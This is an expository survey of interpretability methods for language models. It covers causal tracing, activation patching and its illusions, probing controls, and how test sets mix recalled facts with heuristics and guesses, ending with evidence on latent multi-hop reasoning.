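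Most of this effect came from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. The MLP contribution at the subject's last token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject. To test this, they changed the weights of one such MLP to make the model associate a subject with a new object, such as the Space Needle with Paris.

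Later work weakened this finding. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across their 145 pairs of prompts, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They suspect that noise produces states unlike any that occurred in training. In a task about names, noise reduced the attention that certain heads put on the right name from 58 to 26 percent, and those heads put 21 percent on the wrong name. In some arithmetic tasks, though, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results from noise are false, but they recommend replacement wherever possible.

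They also found that part of the original peak came from restoring several neighbouring MLPs at once. When they restored one at a time, the peak was fairly weak.

Shalev Merin (2026) gives a further reason for caution in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. For the same amount of change at the input, replacing a token with a random word changed the last token's state 10 to 25 times as much, measured in squared size, as adding noise did in Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses causal tracing with noise, applying it to models that send each token through only some of a layer's sub-networks. It measures a difference between two answers, and it chooses layers on one set of facts and tests them on another.

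Even a perfect trace would not separate stored facts from word co-occurrence, because adding noise to a name removes its associations along with any stored facts, as does replacing it with an invented name.

Tracing also did not show where to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) edited 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, each at several layers, and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

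Edits scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and for erasing or strengthening a fact, where tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, while an edit can override that information from many other layers. So a successful edit at the layer where a lens shows "spider" is not evidence that the layer stores the fact.

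### Swapping one concept for another

A test of "spider" itself has to leave the rest of the hidden state alone. The J-lens supplies a direction for every word y, written v_y, which is the row for y in the matrix W_U J. Apart from the effect of normalisation, moving a state along v_spider raises the lens's score for "spider". A swap exchanges the amounts of two such directions:

h′ = h + (c_spider − c_ant)(v_ant − v_spider)

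Here c_spider and c_ant are the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions whose sum comes closest to h. If they are 5 and 1, the swap removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant", which leaves 1 and 5. The amounts have to be computed together because the directions for related words overlap.

Another kind of edit takes the amount from a second prompt. If h* is the state from that prompt and v is a direction of length 1,

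h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h) v

This is activation patching restricted to one direction. For several perpendicular directions, written as the columns of a matrix U, the formula becomes h′ = h + UUᵀ(h* − h). If U covers every direction, this is the ordinary whole-state patch.

### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to a hidden state will disturb the answer, so a changed answer alone is weak evidence that the model uses the decoded word. Four controls help interpret the result. The table applies them to an example where replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

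| Control | Version for the spider prompt | Result if the model uses "spider" |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal size | Add a random vector as long as the change made by the swap | Still 8 |
| Unrelated concept | Swap "spider" for "violin" | Not reliably 6 |
| Whole state | Insert the state from a prompt about an ant | 6, at least about as often as with the swap |
| Untouched fact | Make the same swap in a question about a beaver | Still 4 |

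A random direction is the easiest control to pass. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03, so a random edit has little effect on any particular concept. The unrelated concept is a harder control to pass because it tests whether the model defaults to "6" whenever "spider" is missing.

Edits sometimes fail even the easy control, a comparison with random directions. *JLence*, an independent replication of the J-lens on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, removed 40 J-lens directions from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9b-it. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell by 35.6 percent, but removing 40 random directions lowered it by 31.8 percent, so the drop is weak evidence that reasoning depends on the J-lens directions in particular. The replication used a fixed set of directions instead of the strongest ones in each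 state, and much smaller models than Claude, so it doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues' original result.

The same replication shows why a test of an edit should include a fact that the edit shouldn't change. It swapped "France" for "China" in the middle layers and asked about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The control was a question about Germany's capital, which should have stayed the same. The arrows in the table show the top answer before and after the edit, except where they show a single word's probability.

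| Model | Question about France | Question about Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Europe 0.70 → Asia 0.70 | Probability of Berlin: 0.48 → 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Europe 0.88 → Asia 0.90 | Beijing stays at about 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Paris 0.45 → Beijing 0.42 | Berlin 0.58 → Beijing 0.72 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B passed. In Gemma, the edit changed all four answers about France, which the replication rates as its strongest result, but it also changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing. The swap apparently replaced something closer to "European country" than "France". Gemma would have ranked first if only the questions about France had been considered. One control country in three models is too little to show how the problem depends on model size, though the largest of the three failed.

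### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

Researchers have disagreed about the whole-state control since 2023. Patching along a single direction sometimes changes the answer at a place where replacing the whole state does not. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how this can happen. They call a direction disconnected if it differs between the two prompts but has no influence on the output, and dormant if it could influence the output but is the same in both prompts. Patching along the sum of two such directions writes part of the difference in the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

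Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first number plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. Normally, only the third number carries the input to the output. The hidden states for inputs 5 and 1 differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (2, 2, 0). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along this direction gives the state (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third number is still 1.

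They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the order of the names. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name.

| Patch | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
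|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP is especially vulnerable to this problem because it expands each vector to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its inner state can't affect anything later. Makelov and colleagues found no such subspace in the residual stream after layer 8, and they consider patches there less prone to the illusion. This is reassuring for lens users, who work with the residual stream.

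They also found illusory patches for facts in GPT-2 XL. These patches changed the model's answer even though replacing the MLP's whole state had almost no effect. Editing a fact in an MLP's weights is approximately equivalent to such a patch, so an edit can work by activating a dormant path in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain Hase and colleagues' result.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that hidden states naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. In the copying network, the faithful direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction would therefore look illusory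 by the test that Makelov and colleagues use.

That calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling it to length 1 would strengthen their case, but in this network the rescaled direction moves the output all the way to 5, and so does the rescaled remainder of the illusory direction. The test therefore fails to separate the two directions with or without rescaling, which supports the reply's doubts about the test but not the reply's particular numbers.

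Wu and colleagues also object in their reply that the effect is weak. The learned direction in the MLP made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that consistently removes nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name matters even if it rarely changes the top answer.

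*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines how researchers choose the direction. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state separately add up to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, patching a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer to a movie-review prompt three times as far as patching the whole state did, so patching the rest must move it back by roughly twice the whole-state effect.

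A training goal that always rewards a larger effect will select such directions. The usual form of DAS has this goal, and at most sites inside the models it found directions with larger effects than the whole state, including at some sites where the whole state had no significant effect. Training DAS to match a target effect removed most of the excess. An effect larger than the whole state's is therefore not evidence of a better direction. This applies even to the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, which scored 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole state.

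J-lens directions are not trained to change the answer, so they are not selected for their effect on it. But trying many layers and strengths and reporting the swap with the largest effect reintroduces some of that selection.

### Every word leaves a trace at the answer position

Most lens readings come from the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins. Shalev Merin tested what readings at this position can mean, mainly with arithmetic problems, and set the rules for most tests before running them. The study used two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, and two Ouro models, which pass each input through the same layers up to four times.

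The first experiment used 77 word problems, copied in sets of ten that differ in a single digit. Subtracting a set's average state from the state of each copy removes what the ten copies share. At the last token, a probe trained on the remainder identified the digit with average accuracy between 0.79 and 0.88 in three models and between 0.92 and 0.97 in the fourth. Guessing gives 0.10. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, scored between 0.12 and 0.27. With up to 45,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached 0.52.

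The digit is hard to read because changing it barely alters the state. In Ouro-1.4B, the states for ten copies of a question that differed only in the digit varied just 5 to 7 percent as much as the states for different questions. But the state carried a trace of every kind of token the study varied, including a number in an irrelevant sentence about park benches, and the benches' colour. This is probably because attention heads write roughly the same vector for a copied token in any context, although the paper does not establish the mechanism.

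As a result, a failed probe doesn't show that a value is absent, and a successful one may be detecting only the words from which the value could be computed. On the spider prompt, "webs" will presumably leave a trace at the last token, so a probe for "spider" could succeed by detecting that trace.

### Copies, mixtures and the clamp

Shalev Merin's protocol tries to rule out these explanations one at a time, starting with a copy ceiling. Suppose the state holds only separate copies of two numbers a and b, and a linear probe tries to read (a + b) mod 5, the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. This probe can do no better than the same kind of probe given the identities of a and b directly, so the second probe's accuracy is the ceiling. Accuracy above the ceiling means that the model has combined the numbers in some way.

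A general mixture of a and b would also beat the ceiling, and it would make a − b readable as well as a + b. The second step is therefore an operation swap. Pairs of problems differ only in whether a friend gives someone stickers or takes them away. After removing the copies and the answer, the test measures how much of the remaining variance in the states a + b and a − b each explain. These are the figures for Ouro-1.4B on problems where the full answer is a ± b − c:

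| Problem | Explained by a + b | Explained by a − b | Needed minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a + b | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Needs a − b | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The average of the last column is 0.0045. Any fixed preference for sums or differences cancels in this average, as a fixed preference for "8" did in the difference between contrasts. The needed value explains 0.007 on average, so the ratio of the two averages is about 0.63 (0.64 if calculated from the rounded figures). To pass, the ratio must be at least 0.30 and both entries in the last column must be positive. Shalev Merin set that threshold using 420 artificial sets of states that contained only copies and generic mixtures, where the highest ratio was 0.19.

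The last step tests whether the model uses the decoded value. It edits h to h + UUᵀ(h* − h), where U covers the directions that distinguish the possible values. Before the edit, it removes from U any overlap with the directions of the copied input, a step the paper calls a clamp. Otherwise, the edit could change the answer by changing the copy. The value counts as used if the share of pairs whose answer changes is at least 10 percentage points higher than when a random subspace is edited. It counts as unused if the confidence interval for that difference lies entirely below 2 points. Any other result is unclear.

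Shalev Merin checked the clamp on a task where the model certainly uses the value. Qwen2.5-7B had to write a first result and then use it in a second calculation. The last two rows come from a test of factual recall. All figures are percentages of prompt pairs in which the output changed to the other prompt's value or answer.

| Value and position in Qwen2.5-7B | Whole state | Clamp | Random subspace |
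|---|---|---|---|
| First result, just before the model writes it | 95 | 61 | 0 |
| First result, four tokens before the model finishes using it | 89 | 81 | 0 |
| Unstated country, at the city's name | 85 | 79 | 0 |
| Unstated country, at the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random subspace has the same number of dimensions as U but probably makes a smaller change, so it is a weak control. The paper says the results in the first two rows are also close to guaranteed, because the value is the next token or the token itself. The clamp passed a harder test in five small transformers trained from scratch, where it detected an unwritten value eight tokens before the answer. It beat the random subspace by 60 to 98 points in those models, and it detected no use of the value in control models that never needed it.

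### A readable country with no effect on the answer

The recall test used prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The country is the bridge entity, and the model never writes it. Shalev Merin ran the test on 1,038 cities in 25 countries for which Qwen2.5-7B answered both the country question and the full question correctly.

A simple readout, which compares a state with the average state for each country, identified the country at the last token of the prompt with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 onward. Despite this accuracy, the model seems to have made little use of the country at that token through layer 20, since replacing the whole state there with the one for a city in another country changed no more than 5 percent of answers. The same replacement at layer 24 changed all of them, because by then the state held the capital.

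The model instead used the country information at the city's name. Replacing the whole hidden state there with one from a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82 to 84 percent of prompts between layers 4 and 12. The clamp did so in 79 percent of pairs. Replacing only the information that the tokens of the city's name reveal changed no answers, and neither did using the state from another city in the same country.

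The clamp's lack of effect at the last token adds little, because the whole state had no effect there either. It rules out only that the edit created an effect through a dormant direction. The result also covers only one model and one kind of question. Still, it is direct evidence that a bridge entity can be almost perfectly readable at a position where the answer does not depend on it. Anyone who decodes "spider" at the final "is" should therefore patch both that position and the one at "webs" before claiming that the model uses the word.

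As with the swap of "spider" for "ant", the test doesn't show whether stored knowledge or co-occurrence put the country into the state at the city's name.

### Tests that failed or stayed unclear

The first version of the operation swap compared probe accuracies, and it failed its positive control. Just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote a result, probes could read random functions of the two inputs with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so the correct function could not score noticeably higher. The version that compared shares of variance passed two new controls, one in Qwen2.5-7B and one in Mistral-7B. A third control, in Qwen2.5-1.5B, was unusable because the model solved too few of the problems.

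In the small transformers, the new version also gave a positive result wherever the value was present, whether or not the model used it there. It was also positive in one of 270 artificial sets that had no computed value. A positive result therefore suggests that the value is present, but only the clamp tests whether the model uses it.

The result for Ouro-1.4B is weaker than its ratio suggests. The needed sum explains less than 1 percent of the remaining variance. The test also cannot distinguish a model that first computed a + b from one that computed the final answer and then added c back, because both give the same number. The clamp changed the answer in about 4 percent of pairs, compared with 0.3 percent for a random subspace. Under the rule fixed in advance, the value counted as unused, but that rule relied on a comparison with a − b that later proved weak. With only the random subspace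 as a comparison, it is unclear whether the model uses the value.

Shalev Merin also re-examined a claim by Kudo and colleagues that models work out intermediate results only while writing their reasoning. In a problem such as "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3", the intermediate result is 5. A standard probe read this result in Qwen2.5-7B with 0.64 accuracy before the written reasoning began, which seems to contradict the claim. In 30 percent of pairs, a clamp that left the copied input in place changed the intermediate result the model wrote. With the copy removed, the figure fell to 2 percent, so most of the apparent effect came from the copy. The operation swap gave unclear results at every position before the reasoning.

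But removing the copy can remove too much. When the model answered directly, the removal left only 35 to 54 percent of the intermediate result's directions. In the small transformers, a removal that left 26 to 44 percent made the clamp miss a value in two of five models. One of these misses was a clear false negative, because the same clamp without the removal changed 97 percent of that model's answers.

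Whole-state patches avoid this problem, so Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer, at every layer. In pairs of problems with the same answer but different intermediate results, the patch produced the answer expected if the intermediate result had carried over in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of cases. Patching the input number did so in 88 to 90 percent. In pairs with different answers, the five-token patch gave the other problem's answer in 8 percent of cases, mostly through the "=" sign just before the answer. That was below the 10 percent needed to count. It could reflect a weakly carried result, an answer already forming or copies of the inputs, and this test can't distinguish among them.

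## Separating recalled facts from heuristics and guesses in the test set

Results from patching and causal tracing are usually averages over many prompts, which researchers often select only by whether the model answers them correctly. But a model can give the right birthplace by recalling it, by guessing from the person's name, or by giving a common answer that happens to be right. An average over prompts answered in these different ways may not describe any of these processes.

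### How an average can mislead

Suppose that a model recalls the answers to half of the prompts and guesses the other half from the sound of a name. These are invented patching effects at five layers:

| Prompts | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Guessed from the name | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
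| Average of both | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Average if the guesses had a fifth of the effect | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The average is highest at layer 16, where neither group peaks. In the last row, the effects for the guesses have the same shape but are a fifth as large, as might happen if the model gives its guesses lower probabilities. The average then peaks at layer 12 and looks like recall, even though the model is guessing on half of the prompts.

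Mixtures are also hard to spot in real models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can do a task with the rest of the model disabled. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than a fully disabled one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, so a researcher couldn't tell from a high score that the data mixed two processes.

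A model can also use different circuits for variants of one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as asking about the first or the eighth object in a list. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. None of their tasks was factual recall, but there is little reason to expect its circuits to be more uniform.

### Four kinds of prediction

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed attempt to separate these processes for facts. They built separate test sets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because one model may recall a fact that another has to guess. A heuristic here is a rule of thumb, such as assuming that people with Japanese names are citizens of Japan.

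| Category | How they chose the prompts | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure subjects; the answer is in the top three for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
| Heuristics | Invented names; the answer is in the top three for at least five wordings, and one type of heuristic could explain it | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → "Canada" |
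| Exact recall | Real, popular subjects; a correct answer is in the top three for at least five wordings, and no heuristic test flags it | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

The test of confidence is therefore consistency across wordings, not a high probability. For popularity, they used Wikipedia page views from 2019, with a cutoff of 1,000. Three further tests look for heuristics:

- Name bias: they asked the model to complete "[X] is a common name in the following country:" (or city) and flagged the item if its answer was in the top ten.
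- Prompt bias: they replaced the subject with a word like "He" or "It" and flagged the item if its answer was still in the top ten. This is the removed-subject baseline with a cutoff.
- Word overlap: they flagged answers that match part of the subject, as when a model says that the invented city of Limanaga is the capital of "Lim".

The prompts cover seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and capital. For GPT-2 XL, the exact-recall set has 1,322 prompts but only 191 different facts.

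### How the layer results differed

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each category. To keep high-probability answers from dominating the average, they divided each effect by the total change the noise caused. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall had a clear peak at the subject's last token in the middle-layer MLPs, the same place Meng and colleagues had found one. No position stood out for heuristics. For guesses and generic text, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. The two Llama 2 models gave broadly similar results.

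They then mixed 330 recall prompts, 340 heuristic prompts and 330 guesses. The average again peaked at the subject's last token in the middle layers, although 67 percent of the prompts came from categories that don't clearly show this peak on their own. Someone who saw only this average would probably conclude that the model had recalled all the answers.

Blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80 percent for exact recall, 40 percent for guesses and 7 percent for generic text, but hardly at all for heuristics. Logit lens results also differed by category. For guesses, applying the lens to what each layer adds at the last token often placed the answer in the top ten but not the top three. A lenient rule, such as accepting any answer in the top ten, would therefore count many guesses as decoded answers.

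It is less clear how much these differences reflect the use of heuristics. The heuristic prompts contain only invented names and the recall prompts only well-known real ones, so the curves may differ because of name familiarity. The test set has no items in which the model applies a heuristic to a famous person. The same doubt applies to a small classifier that identified the category from the tracing results with 73 to 78 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

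The same computation can also produce results that look different. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency band generally helped on the others too. In all but the smallest model, a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The tests could detect a real difference, since they found a difference in six small transformers that had learned two separate rules. Saynova and colleagues didn't test whether components that matter for recall also work for heuristics, so their curves suggest, but don't prove, that the processes differ.

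### An audit of CounterFact

Meng and colleagues based their tracing results on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that many later studies also use. GPT-2 XL answers 1,209 of these prompts correctly, and researchers call them the known items. Saynova and colleagues checked the known items for heuristics and popularity. The last column is calculated from their totals.

| Popularity of the subject | Flagged for a heuristic | Not flagged |
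|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 page views | 338 | 478 |
| 1,000 or fewer | 172 | 193 |
| No score given | 0 | 28 |

Of the items in the set, 510 probably reflect heuristics, with 335 showing prompt bias, 155 name bias and 20 both. About 478 probably reflect exact recall, which is only 40 percent of a set that researchers had treated as recalled facts. Some of the flagged prompts give away the answer. One reads that a person "professionally plays the sport of ice", so almost the only plausible next word is "hockey".

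Both numbers are uncertain. CounterFact has only one wording per fact, so the audit couldn't test for guesswork, and some of the 478 may be guesses. A flag shows that a heuristic would give the same answer, but the model may not have used it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that a model may also combine heuristics with exact computation. Still, the prompt-bias flag seems to track a real difference in the model's behavior, since adding noise to the subject lowered the answer's probability less on items with that flag, with a correlation of −0.41.

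The table also shows that the heuristic tests flagged 41 percent of the popular subjects and 47 percent of the others, so choosing popular subjects does little to remove items that a heuristic could answer.

### What later studies change

The warning about mixtures applies to any model, but the layers involved vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the familiar effect in early MLPs, while early attention had the larger effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. The researchers selected 100 prompts per model based only on whether the model answered correctly, so the mix of recall and heuristics may differ between models, which could explain part of the contrast.

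Facts also differ from one another within a model. For each of two models, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took 2,000 correctly answered CounterFact prompts and searched for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer each one correctly. This processing was complete by layer 4.6 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, but some facts needed layer 15 or even 20. In about 80 percent of cases, they found a second, deeper set of layers that also worked, though it is unclear whether the models normally use it. Because this study also selected prompts by correctness alone, some of the variation may come from prompts that the models answered with heuristics instead of recalled facts.

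A more serious problem for layer curves is that association with the subject can look just like recall. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual questions each. They called a wrong answer associated if blocking attention to the subject changed the output more than it did on average for correct answers. An example would be saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears with his name.

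Associated errors and correct answers had nearly the same pattern of effects across layers. Sorting the answers by attention partly explains the similarity in attention effects, but interventions on the hidden states of the subject and the last token gave the same result. Some correct answers might also have come from association, which would make the two groups more alike. Even so, a peak at the subject's last token could reflect either the fact or only an association.

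Popularity filters do not remove these errors. In Llama 3 8B, associated errors made up 14 percent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 percent of those about the least popular.

Popularity has also become a worse proxy for memorisation as models have grown. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the object when given the original text leading up to it, either alone or followed by a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. The gap was much larger for answering questions about encoded facts without written reasoning. The model could do this in several wordings and in both directions for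 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3 percent of those from the least-viewed.

A cutoff of 1,000 page views would therefore discard many facts that a large model has stored. In such models, popularity is a better indicator of how easily the model can recall a fact than of whether it has memorised it. Page views also count visits to a subject's whole page rather than how often the training text states each fact, and a famous person's page can contain facts that appear almost nowhere else.

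### Fixed phrases and failed recall

A model can complete some prompts correctly without a fact or a heuristic, because it has memorised the phrase. A small experiment on GPT-2 XL used causal tracing to compare about 40 prompts of three kinds. The aim was to find, for each kind, the range of layers in which the important information moves from the noised word to the last token.

| Prompt | Example | Layers |
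|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | ".co." → "uk" | about 7–13 |
| Fixed English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | about 15–22 |
| Fact | The capital of Wales → "Cardiff" | about 25–35 |

A test set that includes stock phrases could therefore make recall appear to happen earlier than it does. The evidence is thin, though, and the factual prompts were also longer and harder for the model. A few checks suggested that length mattered little, but difficulty could still explain part of the gap.

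Selecting only correct answers also leaves out facts that a model has stored but fails to produce. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models’ Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied such facts in Llama 2 7B Chat. They wrote up to four wordings for each relation and chose facts that the model got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was not clear.

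They then applied the logit lens at the last token. The correct answer reached the top rank in about 30 percent of wrong outputs and 78 percent of correct ones. These figures use the best layer before the output for each relation, averaged over relations, so the correct answer could have ranked first at some layer in a larger share of outputs. In most failures, the lens gave no sign that the model had retrieved the fact. In some of the others, the correct answer rose and later layers pushed it down again, mainly through their MLPs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports similar late suppression when models count characters.

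Part of the gap between 30 and 78 percent may have little to do with recall. In a sample of about 200 errors, just over half named a wrong entity, and the rest were evasive or irrelevant. If a reply begins "not clear", there is no particular reason to expect the correct answer at the top of the readout at that position. Jiang and colleagues also define a known fact loosely, requiring a correct answer for only one wording, while Saynova and colleagues treat an answer that appears for only one wording as a guess. Some apparent failures of recall may therefore involve facts that the model never knew but once guessed correctly.

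### A filtering procedure

These studies suggest the following procedure for building a test set of recalled facts. The researcher needs to fix the thresholds before looking at any layer results.

1. Write at least six wordings of each question, and keep facts that the model answers correctly in at least five.
2. Replace the subject with "he" or "it", then with an invented name of the same kind. Set aside items whose answer still ranks high.
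3. Set aside answers that overlap with the subject's name or complete a stock phrase.
4. Ask a second question about the same subject that has a different answer of the same type, such as where Obama was born and where he studied. Set the item aside if the model gives the same answer to both.
5. Record how often the subject and object appear together in the training text, or page views if the text is not public. Report results across the whole range instead of applying one cutoff.
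6. Plot the layer curves for every group, including the items set aside, and show how widely the peaks of individual prompts vary.

Two-step questions need a further filter for shortcuts. Rai and colleagues form the groups differently, by clustering prompts according to the connections that matter most for each one. This method needs no labels, but they treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

Filtering removes many items. The CounterFact audit left 478 of 1,209, and testing several wordings of each fact would probably remove more. Using many wordings of the same fact does not make up for the loss, because 1,322 prompts about 191 facts are much weaker evidence than 1,322 separate facts.

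Filtering the test set also makes it less typical. A name filter would remove Enrico Fermi's birthplace, even if the model had memorised it, because his name sounds Italian. A popularity cutoff would then keep only the famous people among those whose names don't suggest where they were born. Layer results from such a sample may not hold for ordinary facts.

Some heuristics will still get past the filters. The invented names that Saynova and colleagues used are also a good negative control for the filters. In GPT-2 XL, they found no heuristic behind 1,771 confident answers about these names and exactly one behind 8,352. More than half of the misses concerned capitals, for which there was no name test. In other misses, the model seems to have confused the invented person with a real one, for example when it said Nina Schopenhauer's field was philosophy.

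## Two-step questions: a real middle step or a memorised shortcut

Two-step questions seem to avoid these heuristics. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the name "Dallas" gives no hint of "Austin", and the prompt never mentions Texas, the bridge entity. If a lens shows "Texas" in the middle layers and the model then answers "Austin", it looks very much as if the model worked out the state and then looked up its capital.

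But "Texas", like "spider", could appear by association alone, and the model may have learned a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model might also add up two associations, one with Texas in general and one with capitals.

| Route to "Austin" | Is "Texas" readable? | Answer after swapping "Texas" for "California" |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: the model works out the state, then finds its capital | Yes | Sacramento |
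| Shortcut: the model goes straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" | Probably, by association | Austin |
| Sum: "Dallas" raises everything Texan, "capital" raises every capital, and "Austin" gets both | Probably | Probably Sacramento |

A lens reading can't distinguish between these routes. A successful swap is evidence against the shortcut, but distinguishing a chain from a sum requires further evidence.

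### Test questions that leave no shortcut

Early work looked for each step separately. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether describing him, instead of someone else, made the model recall him more strongly in its hidden states, and whether stronger recall made the model better at using what it knew about him. For some types of relation, they found evidence of both steps in more than 80 percent of prompts. On average, though, only the first step had substantial evidence and grew stronger in larger models. Word association also predicts success on this step, because "Superstition" and "Stevie Wonder" often occur together.

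The obvious way to remove direct links is to drop every question whose subject and answer appear together in the training text. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) reports that earlier work that eliminated shortcuts found only limited evidence that large models reason without writing out the steps.

Invented facts offer a stricter test, because no earlier text can link them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught such facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. That success is good evidence of a middle step, since the models can't have memorised the combined answer. The failures are harder to interpret, because models may use facts learned in brief extra training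 differently from facts learned in the original training.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, avoided that problem by combining real facts that people rarely write about together. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. The models had to answer at once, without writing any reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers:

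| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

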